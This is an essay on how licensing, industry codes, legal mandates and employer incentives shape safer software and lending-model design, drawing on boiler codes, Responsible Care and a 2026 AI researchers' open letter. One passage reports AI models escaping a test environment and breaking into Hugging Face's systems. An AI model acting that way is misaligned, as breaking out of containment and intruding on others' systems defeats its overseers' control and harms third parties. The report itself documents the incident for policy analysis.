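In the United States, each state licenses its own engineers. A candidate usually passes an exam on engineering fundamentals, works for several years, and then takes a second exam in one discipline to become a professional engineer, or PE. The state gives the licence legal force, but engineers write the exams and sit on the licensing boards, so licensing combines a professional norm with regulation.

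In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. ACM's governing council opposed licensing the following year, and in 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society, the other main professional body in computing, because it thought the project had become too closely tied to licensing. ACM argued that software engineering had no settled body of knowledge that would ensure reliable software, so the public would take a licence as assurance that an engineer's work was safe when no exam could establish that. It also objected that the existing route to a licence tested candidates on branches of engineering that programmers rarely use.

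Supporters replied that software affected public health, safety and welfare as much as bridges and chemical plants did, and the public deserved the same protection. A group that included NSPE, the IEEE Computer Society and the Texas licensing board promoted this view from 2007. C+S Engineer Media's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state licensing boards wrote letters in support. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which sets the licensing exams for all the states, then agreed to develop a software exam.

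The software engineering PE exam opened in 2013, but hardly anyone took it. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports 81 candidates over five annual sittings, or about 16 a year, in a country with more than a million software developers. In April 2017 only 15 people took it for the first time. Among NCEES's other annual exams, chemical engineering had 317 first-time candidates, and even naval architecture and marine engineering had 55. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. When it announced that it would end the software exam, it counted only 19 registrations for April 2018. It gave the last exam in April 2019.

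The lack of regulation explains these numbers more simply than ACM's position does. Tim Miller, who ran NCEES's exams, told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the profession. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, and that exemption covers most people who write software. A programmer who passed the exam had spent months studying for a qualification that no employer required and few customers had heard of. In the adoption condition, the individual engineer incurred C and got almost no R.

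The history of the exam is therefore good evidence that a voluntary licence attracts few engineers when there is no legal requirement or market demand for it. Too few engineers were ever licensed to compare them with the rest, so the exam's history can't show whether licensed engineers build safer software. ACM's objection also still applies to interpretable models, because examiners can't test whether a candidate knows how to build a readable model until the profession agrees on what counts as readable.

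### How engineers' rules for boilers became law

Mechanical engineers avoided this difficulty with steam boilers by writing rules for the product instead of the person. Histories commonly report at least 10,000 recorded boiler explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910, or about 250 a year. In March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts imposed boiler rules in 1907, and Ohio followed in 1911.

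Manufacturers now faced the prospect of different rules in every state, so a boiler they could sell in Ohio might be illegal elsewhere. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write one set of rules. The committee produced the boiler code of 1914, which the society issued early in 1915. Most states eventually adopted the code as law.

The heart of such a code is arithmetic. For the cylindrical shell of a boiler, the rule was

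highest permitted pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (radius × safety factor)

where joint efficiency is the strength of the riveted seam as a share of the strength of the solid plate. For a new boiler the safety factor was 5, which means that in theory the shell would burst only at five times the permitted pressure. If the steel can bear 55,000 pounds per square inch, the plate is half an inch thick, the seam is 80% as strong as the plate and the radius is 30 inches, the limit is 22,000 ÷ 150, or about 147 pounds per square inch. The designer leaves a margin for errors that nobody has found yet, which is what makes this a safe design. An inspector can check it without knowing anything about the designer's character.

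Boiler explosions became much rarer in the following decades, even though engineers were using higher pressures. The code was not the only cause. Steel improved over the same period, and insurance companies, which had inspected boilers since the 1860s, stood to lose money if a boiler they covered exploded. No comparable country had these other conditions without the code, so its separate effect is hard to measure. Massachusetts legislated before ASME's committee met, and the prospect of conflicting laws gave manufacturers a reason to want a common standard. The case supports the claim that engineers are good at writing the rules, but it doesn't show that they would have followed those rules if no state had enforced them.

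Some safe designs for lending models would fit this pattern. For example, an inspector could check the constraint on missed payments with a proof or, if the model is simple, by reading the points it assigns. Readability is harder to quantify. A committee could limit a scorecard to ten terms, but a model with ten obscure terms may be harder to follow than one with fifteen familiar ones.

### The chemical industry's code without penalties

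The chemical industry offers a test of what shared standards do when nobody enforces them. The American public lost confidence in chemical companies in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care and made every member adopt it. Jennifer Nash, writing for the National Academies, observes that trade association codes have appeared only in industries that the public thinks lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

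*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme of ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to adopt practices but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association running the programme called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when the paper was written the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

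King and Lenox used the programme to test two theories. Many economists expect a code without penalties to fail because companies with poor records will join to hide among better ones, then complete the paperwork without changing their practices. Institutional theorists, who draw on DiMaggio and Powell, expect the code to succeed through the three pressures. They predict that executives will shame laggards at meetings (coercive pressure), members will come to share the code's values (normative), and companies will copy one another's best methods (mimetic). If the second theory is right, members should have improved faster than comparable companies outside the programme.

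Members of the chemical industry association reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the student newspaper that he and King had sampled 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressures to conform, even in a powerful industry association, and that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties.

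A company that improves slowly can look like a success. In a hypothetical case, a member of the programme cuts its emissions by 3% a year while companies outside it cut theirs by 6%. After ten years, the member can truthfully announce that its emissions have fallen by 26%, although the other companies' emissions have fallen by 46%. The public hears the member's figure because the member advertises it, but nobody advertises the comparison with the other companies.

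The study is strong evidence against the claim that Responsible Care made members cut pollution faster, and it measured pollution itself rather than opinions or documents. Research on professional norms rarely produces evidence this strong. But the study doesn't prove that the code slowed members' progress, because companies that join a trade association may differ from others in ways that plant size and product type don't capture, such as the age of their equipment.

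King and Lenox also suggest that a code can make matters worse, because a company sued over pollution could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and so wasn't negligent. A strong norm can raise p, the chance of a penalty, but a norm that any company can claim to follow may lower p by hiding which companies actually comply.

The nuclear power industry had a tougher arrangement. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants, and King and Lenox report that it had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The engineers' judgement was effective there because a public authority could act on it. Responsible Care had no outside verification before 2002 and has since changed, so the study's findings apply to its early form and not to every industry code.

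Responsible Care was a promise between chemical companies, and executives ran it. A norm among software engineers might influence behaviour more, because engineers move between employers and care what their peers think of them. The companies developing the most advanced AI models provided a test of this in the summer of 2026.

### Why AI researchers asked the government for help

On July 28, 2026, employees of rival AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then move too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" to pace that work. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model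 development*, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The letter can be read as a sign of professional strength, because researchers at companies that compete fiercely for staff and customers publicly agreed on a question of safety. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Establishing such knowledge is one function of a profession. An engineer who worries about the pace of research may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone, and she has less reason to once she can see a thousand colleagues' names. Employers also responded quickly. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the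 world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes supportive statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Meta declined to comment.

Yet the signatories wrote that they couldn't solve the problem themselves because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. In this invented version, two labs each choose whether to develop new models carefully or to race, and the numbers are the value of each outcome to the first lab.

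| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab is careful | 6 | 1 |
| First lab races | 8 | 3 |

Each lab gains 2 by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 3, although both would get 6 if they were careful. A professional norm could change this if a lab that broke it lost more than 2 in standing, staff or self-respect. A rule could also change it if the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught (p) times the fine (F), were more than 2. With a fine of 10, the regulator would need to catch more than one violation in five. If nobody can tell how fast a rival is moving, p is close to zero and the size of the fine hardly matters. Verification would raise p, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts' view that the labs want a neutral, government-backed system that can verify a slowdown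 and hold every company to the same rules.

The signatories included Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They have more power over their companies' research than almost any engineer, yet they stated that their own judgement wasn't enough. This limit is therefore hard to attribute to a lack of authority, which is the usual reason engineers' norms fail inside companies.

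That statement calls for some caution. An executive who doesn't want to slow down can use competition as an excuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the letter's wording, so the letter wasn't simply a profession making demands of its employers. A lab can also slow down alone for a while. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The dilemma is strongest for a long or open-ended slowdown, which gives rivals time to pull ahead.

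The letter's requests were also modest, and signing it committed nobody to building anything differently. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, only the option of one later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supported the letter, thought its drafters had balanced what they could say against who would sign. They left out the full scale of the danger as some of them saw it, and distinguished preparing to slow down from slowing down. If a profession can agree on a norm only by keeping it vague, the norm resembles Responsible Care's instruction to reduce waste by some unstated amount.

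Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This is closer to a profession refusing bad work, because the signatories named something they wanted their own employers not to do.

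It is less clear whether individual engineers can safely follow a norm when their employer objects. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

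OpenAI denied this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders. They wrote that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the three had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

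Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a stronger profession might have provided something the case lacked, which is an outside body to settle disputes over disclosure. Engineers can't maintain a norm across companies without telling outsiders something about their work, and an employer has a legitimate interest in controlling what they tell. In a profession with enforceable rules, a body outside the company could decide how much an engineer may disclose to an independent evaluator and hear any dispute afterwards. A licence wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from firing the three researchers, but they might have been able to appeal to such a body, rather than only publish an open letter.

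In that letter they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it is allowing at least some form of embedded evaluator. Amodei has published an essay describing steps Anthropic has taken on its own and listing five things he thinks AI legislation should include.

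## The argument for legal mandates

The AI researchers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted government help because no company could easily slow down alone. Supporters of legal mandates see the same problem in more ordinary products, including loans.

When a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, the lender loses only the profit on one loan, and the applicant bears most of the harm. She can't pick a more careful lender because she never sees the models lenders use.

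Competition adds to the cost of careful design. In the invented example of the adoption condition, the scorecard cost the lender $200,000 more than the trees and was worth $150,000 in savings and reputation. Suppose $80,000 of that cost is profit lost to rivals whose black-box models predict slightly better. A lender that adopts the scorecard alone ends up $50,000 worse off. If every lender adopts one, none loses customers to a black-box rival, so the cost falls to $120,000 and each lender ends up $30,000 better off. Each could still gain by secretly going back to the trees, so supporters of mandates want a penalty and not just an agreement.

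Firms can also know about a problem and not act on it. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) cites a 2019 McKinsey survey in which 39% of respondents recognised explainability as a risk but only 21% said they were actively addressing it. The survey is old and doesn't show why the others weren't addressing the risk, but it fits the view that firms need some pressure to act on risks they know about.

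### What different rules require a regulator to know

A law can prescribe the design itself, as the boiler code did once states had adopted it. Compliance is then easy to check, because an inspector only has to measure the boiler's plate. But the regulator has to know in advance which designs are safe and revise the rule when engineers find better ones. Every lender would have to follow a rule such as a ten-term limit on scorecards, even if it were a bad idea.

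A performance rule, such as a limit on exhaust emissions, sets a result and lets the firm decide how to reach it. The regulator doesn't have to understand the engine but does have to measure its emissions in normal use, and Volkswagen's software kept regulators from measuring these accurately.

Laws that require disclosure or audits let the firm decide how to design its system and what results it should achieve. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. To enforce this duty properly, the regulator has to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones. That is hard when the lender uses a black-box model, because the lender may not know the real reasons either.

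Other rules require a firm to follow a set process for managing risk. Aviation regulators use the standard DO-178C, under which developers plan, document and check their software at each stage. With such rules, the regulator has to know whether the process affects the product or only produces documents. Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) note in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* that DO-178C leads to long development and certification times. They also report complaints that Common Criteria, a security certification, rewards documentation over testing.

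Liability applies only after someone has suffered harm. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) gives the example of strict product liability in the United States, under which a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer chose the design. The rule is meant to make manufacturers test their products, since they have the expertise and consumers presumably don't. A court needs to know that the design caused the injury, but no official has to predict the danger. Liability works better for an exploding boiler than for a refused loan, because the borrower may not know that she has grounds to sue.

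All of these rules have drawbacks. Doshi-Velez and Kortz observe that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would also see fewer patients. They expect a duty to explain every automated decision to burden small companies most. Such a duty could also lead people to choose a worse decision because it is easier to defend.

### Rudin's two mandates

Rudin thinks the law has required the wrong thing. As she reads the European Union's data protection regulation, it requires at most an explanation of an automated decision, and it's unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. A lender could comply by attaching a post-hoc explanation to its tree-based model.

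She first proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggests treating the sale of a black box in such cases as a kind of false advertising. Because the ban would destroy the business of licensing secret models, she proposes paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public. She expects this to appeal mostly to academics and charitable foundations. She thinks the ban could end the sale of secret recidivism models and possibly credit-scoring models, but warns that applying it too broadly might drive companies away from work that benefits society.

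Rudin's second proposal is less strict and would require any organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The organisation could still use the black box, but everyone could see how much accuracy, if any, the extra complexity had added. Rudin also expects this duty to make organisations try interpretable methods, and do so carefully, since a poor attempt would invite criticism.

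Both proposals require someone to establish how accurate the best interpretable model is. Rudin places this burden on the organisation, which would have to show that no equally good interpretable model exists, but a firm can't fully prove that. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three-rule alternative to COMPAS, can certify that no list of rules scores better on a given dataset, for a given penalty on length. The certificate doesn't cover scorecards, small decision trees or types of model not yet invented. Because Rudin wants the definition of interpretability to vary by field, a firm also has no fixed list of alternatives to rule out.

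Proving that an interpretable model exists is much easier than proving that none does, since one example is enough. The people most eager to find one usually don't have the data, though. Rudin could challenge COMPAS because records from Broward County were available, but outsiders have no such access to a lender's files.

"Equally accurate" also needs a margin. If a model is right 80% of the time on 1,000 test cases, its true accuracy could easily be 2.5 percentage points higher or lower. Running both models on the same cases narrows the uncertainty, but a gap of half a point would still be hard to establish. If the test is too small to settle the question, the side with the burden of proof loses. The lender will therefore want a large test if it must show that its trees are better, but will be happy with a small one if the regulator must show that the scorecard is as good.

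A firm that prefers its black box also has an incentive to search badly for an interpretable alternative. Suppose the lender's trees have an AUC of 80 and a carefully built scorecard would reach 79.5. The team could spend an afternoon fitting a single decision tree with a method from 1984, get 74, and accurately report that this tree trails by six points. Rudin makes a similar complaint about research, questioning whether it is fair to judge interpretable models by comparing a 1984 algorithm with a 2018 neural network.

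Criticism would deter a firm from searching half-heartedly for an interpretable model only if critics could repeat the search. A regulator could specify which methods the firm must try and how long it must tune them, although the list would soon go out of date. It could also give an outside team confidential access to the data. The FICO contest unintentionally tested this arrangement, and Rudin's team built an interpretable model that the organisers hadn't expected. A regulator couldn't run a contest for every lender, but the chance of being chosen might make lenders search harder.

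### How audits can make firms hide

In the adoption condition, the regulator controls p, the chance of a penalty. Lambin and Raizonville built a mathematical model in which the firm's choice of design also affects p.

The model has two players. A firm earns a fixed revenue from an algorithm that may do something harmful, which they call misconduct, possibly without the firm's knowledge. A regulator can audit the firm and fine it. The firm first decides how explainable to make the algorithm, starting from the level it would have if there were no regulation. Making it more explainable costs money or accuracy, and so does making it less explainable. The firm then decides how much to spend on preventing misconduct, while the regulator decides how often to audit. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with the adoption condition, the firm tries to minimise

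cost of changing explainability + cost of preventing misconduct + (1 − q) × m × h × F

where q is the chance that the algorithm behaves properly, m is the chance of an audit, h is the chance that an audit finds misconduct when there is some, and F is the fine. The chance of a penalty, p, is therefore (1 − q) × m × h. The regulator wants to minimise

(1 − m × h) × (1 − q) × K + cost of auditing

where K is the harm that misconduct does to society. The harm occurs only if both the firm and the regulator miss the problem, because the model assumes that they look for it before the algorithm goes into large-scale use.

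The threat of a fine makes firms want to prevent misconduct, and explainability makes it cheaper for them to find and fix it. If explainability does not affect the regulator's audits, firms therefore always invest in it.

Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are then strengthens the effect. The regulator audits firms with explainable algorithms less, because they have probably done more to prevent misconduct. Firms expect this, so they invest more.

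The result can reverse if explainability also helps the auditor. In this invented example, the chance of an audit is 50% and the fine is $2,000,000.

| Design | Chance of misconduct | Chance an audit finds it | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 20% | 10% | $20,000 |
| Scorecard, if it doesn't help auditors | 10% | 10% | $10,000 |
| Scorecard, if it does help auditors | 10% | 80% | $80,000 |

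In the last row, the scorecard halves the chance of misconduct but quadruples the expected fine. The lender would have to cut the chance of misconduct to 2.5% for the scorecard's expected fine to match the trees'. Unless the scorecard makes prevention much cheaper, the lender does better with the trees, and may even profit from making them harder to understand, which Lambin and Raizonville call obfuscation. A bigger fine doesn't help, because doubling it would double the scorecard's disadvantage from $60,000 to $120,000.

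Disclosing an algorithm's explainability to the regulator can also do harm. A regulator with a limited budget may prefer to audit firms whose algorithms it can understand, because those audits are more likely to find problems. Lambin and Raizonville call this regulatory opportunism. Firms that expect it invest less in explainability than they would if the regulator couldn't see their choice. This happens when the fine is small and explainability helps auditors a lot but does little to make prevention cheaper. One remedy they suggest is for the legislature to change the regulator's goals so that it has no reason to target firms that are easier to audit.

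In the worst case, the regulator can't detect anything in the algorithm as it stands, so auditing is pointless. The regulator doesn't audit, and the firm invests in neither explainability nor prevention. Lambin and Raizonville think this helps explain why so many algorithms are black boxes. When audits would backfire, they recommend either leaving firms alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability. A minimum standard brings back the problem of the design rule, since the regulator would have to define and measure explainability.

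The model contains no data, so it can't show how often firms hide in this way. It also assumes the trade-off between accuracy and explainability that Rudin disputes, which the paper illustrates with a DARPA chart much like the one she criticises. If she is right, explainability requires giving up less accuracy than the model implies, but firms still benefit from being hard to audit.

A more important simplification is that the regulator never fines an innocent firm. In practice, a lender might want a readable model so that it could defend itself. Lambin and Raizonville acknowledge that firms would have much stronger reasons to invest in explainability if they had to prove their innocence. That supports Rudin's decision to put the burden of proof on the organisation with the black box.

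### Ten weeks of writing a rule and trying to beat it

Nahar and colleagues studied whether anyone could write a clear, enforceable rule about explaining AI decisions. Two undergraduates led the work for ten weeks, each advised by a doctoral student and a professor. The sociology student wrote the rule, and the computer science student had to comply with it.

After a week of background reading, they went through seven weekly rounds. In each round, the sociology student drafted a rule, and the computer science student tried to satisfy it by producing explanations for models that predicted outcomes such as heart disease, sepsis or loan default. She often also built an obviously bad model or explanation that still met the rule, to expose its loopholes. The whole team then discussed what had gone wrong.

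The early drafts of the rule were poor. One required a plain-language statement of how the tool worked, but the engineers couldn't tell what to include beyond that it used a model. Another required "confidence" scores, which could have meant several things. When the rule referred to industry best practice instead, the engineers pointed out that no agreed practice existed. A limit of three lines of 12-point type left too little room to explain anything and ruled out charts.

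In one attempt to get round the rule, the computer science student trained a sepsis model on unbalanced data to bias its predictions. She explained that the model weighed age heavily for people over 50 because they had higher rates of sepsis. This explanation met the rule, but her colleagues sensed that something was wrong, and their questions helped reveal the bias. Nahar and colleagues suggest that regulators might also recognise a bad explanation even if they cannot define a good one. That is encouraging, but a regulator with thousands of filings to read would have less time to ask questions.

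The drafts improved when the team discussed whom an explanation was for. The engineers had been writing for regulators and loan officers, and the policy side asked about the customer whose loan the bank had refused. By the seventh week, the draft required a guide at an eighth-grade reading level, an example of dangerous misuse, an explanation of individual decisions, and information for people affected by a decision they hadn't made.

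The team also changed its mind about evidence. At first it relied on documents and technical charts. In the sixth week, an adviser asked how a developer could ensure that users didn't misunderstand the output, and the team concluded that the only way to find out was to test explanations on people. But the seventh-week draft didn't require developers to show that their explanations worked.

The experiment involved one small team using public datasets, and nobody stood to lose money. A company's lawyers would search harder for loopholes than a student on a summer project. The experiment does show that repeatedly trying to cheat a rule is a useful way to improve it before it becomes law. But all the models were black boxes with explanations added afterwards, and the seventh-week draft of the rule would have let a lender keep its tree-based models.

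### Symbolic compliance

The main objection to mandates is that firms can satisfy them without changing what they do. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this objection in *Working Law* (2016), where she asks why so much inequality remained in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out Edelman's account and applies it to privacy.

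In Edelman's account, the trouble started because the Act banned discrimination at work without defining it or specifying how courts should recognise it. Personnel managers and company lawyers had to decide what the law required, and they saw their task as reducing the risk of lawsuits. They created policies, training, diversity officers and internal complaint procedures, so employees now took complaints first to someone who worked for their employer. They also shared these measures with colleagues at other companies.

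Judges at first mentioned these procedures only in passing, then treated them as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, and in some cases eventually accepted their existence as proof that it hadn't. The Supreme Court encouraged this. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), it held that having a complaint procedure didn't in itself protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, but suggested that a better procedure might. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), it set out a formal defence for employers that had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. A company could cite its diversity officer or review board as evidence in court even if the officer had no power or the board rejected every complaint.

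Waldman finds the same pattern in privacy law, drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at compliance software firms, as well as product demonstrations and industry literature. Some requirements, such as "privacy by design", are so unclear that compliance staff can decide what they mean. Clearer requirements often concern procedure, so a company can meet them with software that generates the right records. He argues that audits, training and paper trails then substitute for actual protection. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), Waldman adds that US policymakers had introduced more than fifty proposals for comprehensive privacy laws in three years, and that most combined individual rights with internal compliance.

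If this is right, making a rule more precise won't necessarily help, because precise rules about paperwork are the easiest to satisfy without changing anything else. A duty to explain loan refusals would be especially vulnerable to this problem. A lender could buy a tool that attaches four reasons to every refusal, and keep a record of each one, without changing any of its decisions.

Waldman's evidence is strong on how companies interpret the law but weaker on what the law achieved. Interviews can't show how much data companies would have collected without the law, so measurements of what privacy, credit and hiring laws have changed are a better test. Similarly, persistent inequality doesn't prove that civil rights law failed, since inequality might have been greater without it. Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers, and that a policy can be a first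 step towards changing a company's habits. He also thinks privacy law can still be reformed.

### Requiring evidence of changed decisions

Supporters of mandates can reply that symbolic compliance is a fault of rules that accept documents as proof. A rule could instead require evidence about the decisions themselves. Doshi-Velez and Kortz describe a precedent in American discrimination law. A person who alleges discrimination must usually offer some evidence of intent before the other side has to explain itself. But in certain areas, including employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes people of one race or gender can be enough to require an explanation. An employer can't respond to such statistics just by pointing to its training programme.

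Automated decisions are easier to test in this way than human ones, because a model can be run on the same case any number of times. A regulator could submit 10,000 pairs of loan applications that were identical except for one extra missed payment, and count how often the worse record got the better score. It wouldn't need to see inside the model, so the lender could keep its trade secrets. Doshi-Velez and Kortz describe the same method for race, but warn that a model can reconstruct race from other information, such as shopping patterns. Changing only the entry for race would then miss the problem. They conclude that firms must be allowed to collect sensitive information such as race to test for its influence.

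*Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* compares what companies said with what they did after the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, in 2020. It examines more than 2,500 apps in Spain's Google Play store and finds that companies' privacy policies diverged from where they sent data. The paper argues that studies relying on companies' own reports may underestimate how many break the law. Regulators can check the data transfers instead of reading the policies.

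Some outcomes are harder to observe. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't report how many refusals were mistakes. A regulator could require the lender to make small loans to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but the regulator would have to decide who pays for the defaults. Firms may also learn to recognise a regulator's tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests, unless the regulator draws its test cases from ordinary business.

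Testing a system's decisions also can't replace a rule that the system be readable. A lender could keep using a black box that passed every test, and a rejected applicant still couldn't find out whether a mistyped entry was the reason. Statistics can reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions but, as Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out, not who was to blame for a particular one.

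## The argument that employers' incentives decide

Laws, codes and good evidence can change a lending model only if people who work for the lender act on them. Supporters of the incentives view think most attempts at safer design fail at this step. The engineer who prefers the scorecard usually doesn't set the launch date, hire the analysts or approve the release. Persuading her that the scorecard is better, or binding her to a professional code, will change little unless the people who make those decisions gain from using the scorecard.

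A design can pay off for the firm and still look like a loss to the manager who has to approve it. In the adoption condition, a scorecard with an engineering benefit (B) of $210,000 was worth its extra cost (C) of $200,000 even without a norm or a law. Suppose the scorecard saves the lender $70,000 a year for three years, but the lender pays the whole cost in the first. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results sees a loss of $130,000. The total savings exceed the cost only in the third year, and she may have changed jobs by then.

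The ACM experiment tested whether a code of ethics changes what developers intend to do, while the incentives view is mostly about whether they carry out their good intentions.

### How far an engineer's objection gets

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and let them decide what counted as ethical. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. These engineers had an average of 17 years of coding experience.

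Some concerns were about bugs. One interviewee reported a fault that affected the safety of construction cranes. The company welcomed the report because several cranes had recently been in high-profile accidents, and it traced the fault to a data entry error. Other concerns were about features that somebody had asked for. Another interviewee suggested that a virtual reality product should offer different skin colours and work for people with one hand, and was told that nobody had asked for it.

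A few engineers objected to the whole product or business, which better code wouldn't have fixed. A contractor had to build a model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt, so that a client could sell them high-interest loans. An engineer at a payday lender thought that raising his concern would amount to asking the founders to close the company, and he expected them to reply, "Alright, leave, I guess."

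Widder and colleagues found that engineers' concerns were harder to resolve the more they called the organisation's goals into question. Money worries, immigration status, workplace culture and company incentives limited what engineers could achieve, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't get their concerns resolved. A readable scorecard should be fairly easy to win, since the lender can change models without changing its goals. It should still be harder to win than a bug fix, because the engineer is asking the lender to spend time, and perhaps give up some accuracy, to replace a model that already works.

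The participants volunteered because they had a concern to report, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. It may also understate engineers' influence, because someone who pointed out a problem that was quickly fixed might not remember it as an ethical concern. Misgivings do seem to be common, since IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of the 421 developers in a larger survey had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

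Engineers often think that product managers have the power that engineers lack. A product manager decides what a software team works on and when the result is ready for customers. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and found that they saw themselves as upholding standards that senior management had set, rather than deciding ethical questions themselves. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already checked the product.

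The product managers said their employers rewarded getting products to customers. One described the position of someone whose product is held up: "I want to get promoted, but I can't because I can't ship this thing." If engineers leave ethical decisions to product managers, and product managers leave them to executives, a team can release a product without anyone having made those decisions.

### What 161 studies found inside companies

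These studies are small, so the case for the incentives view depends more on how often others have found the same thing. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI work. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched research databases, then followed citations forwards and backwards until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed research published up to August 2025. The field grew from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024.

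Practitioners became more aware of AI ethics. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even people without a formal role in responsible AI could explain why it mattered. Most of this evidence comes from different groups of people, who may have differed in other ways. But one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

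Much of this awareness seems to have come from employers and the law. Practitioners in the United States and Britain often first learned of the subject when their company introduced a policy. Those in continental Europe were more consistently aware of it and often mentioned the EU's data protection regulation. Privacy, which has the most established law behind it, came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns.

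Work on explaining models also became more organised. In studies published before 2022, team members usually improvised this work without guidance or support. Since 2023, many studies have described companies that set goals for explainability, run internal audits, and assign people to design explanations.

One of these studies, *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024), is based on interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. According to Deng and colleagues, the interviewees' companies had formal requirements for explainability that came from regulation, client and business demands, corporate risk management, and internal ethics policies. Engineers' own opinions of good design are not among these sources, but they do appear elsewhere in the interviews, where several practitioners valued explanations as a way to debug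 their models.

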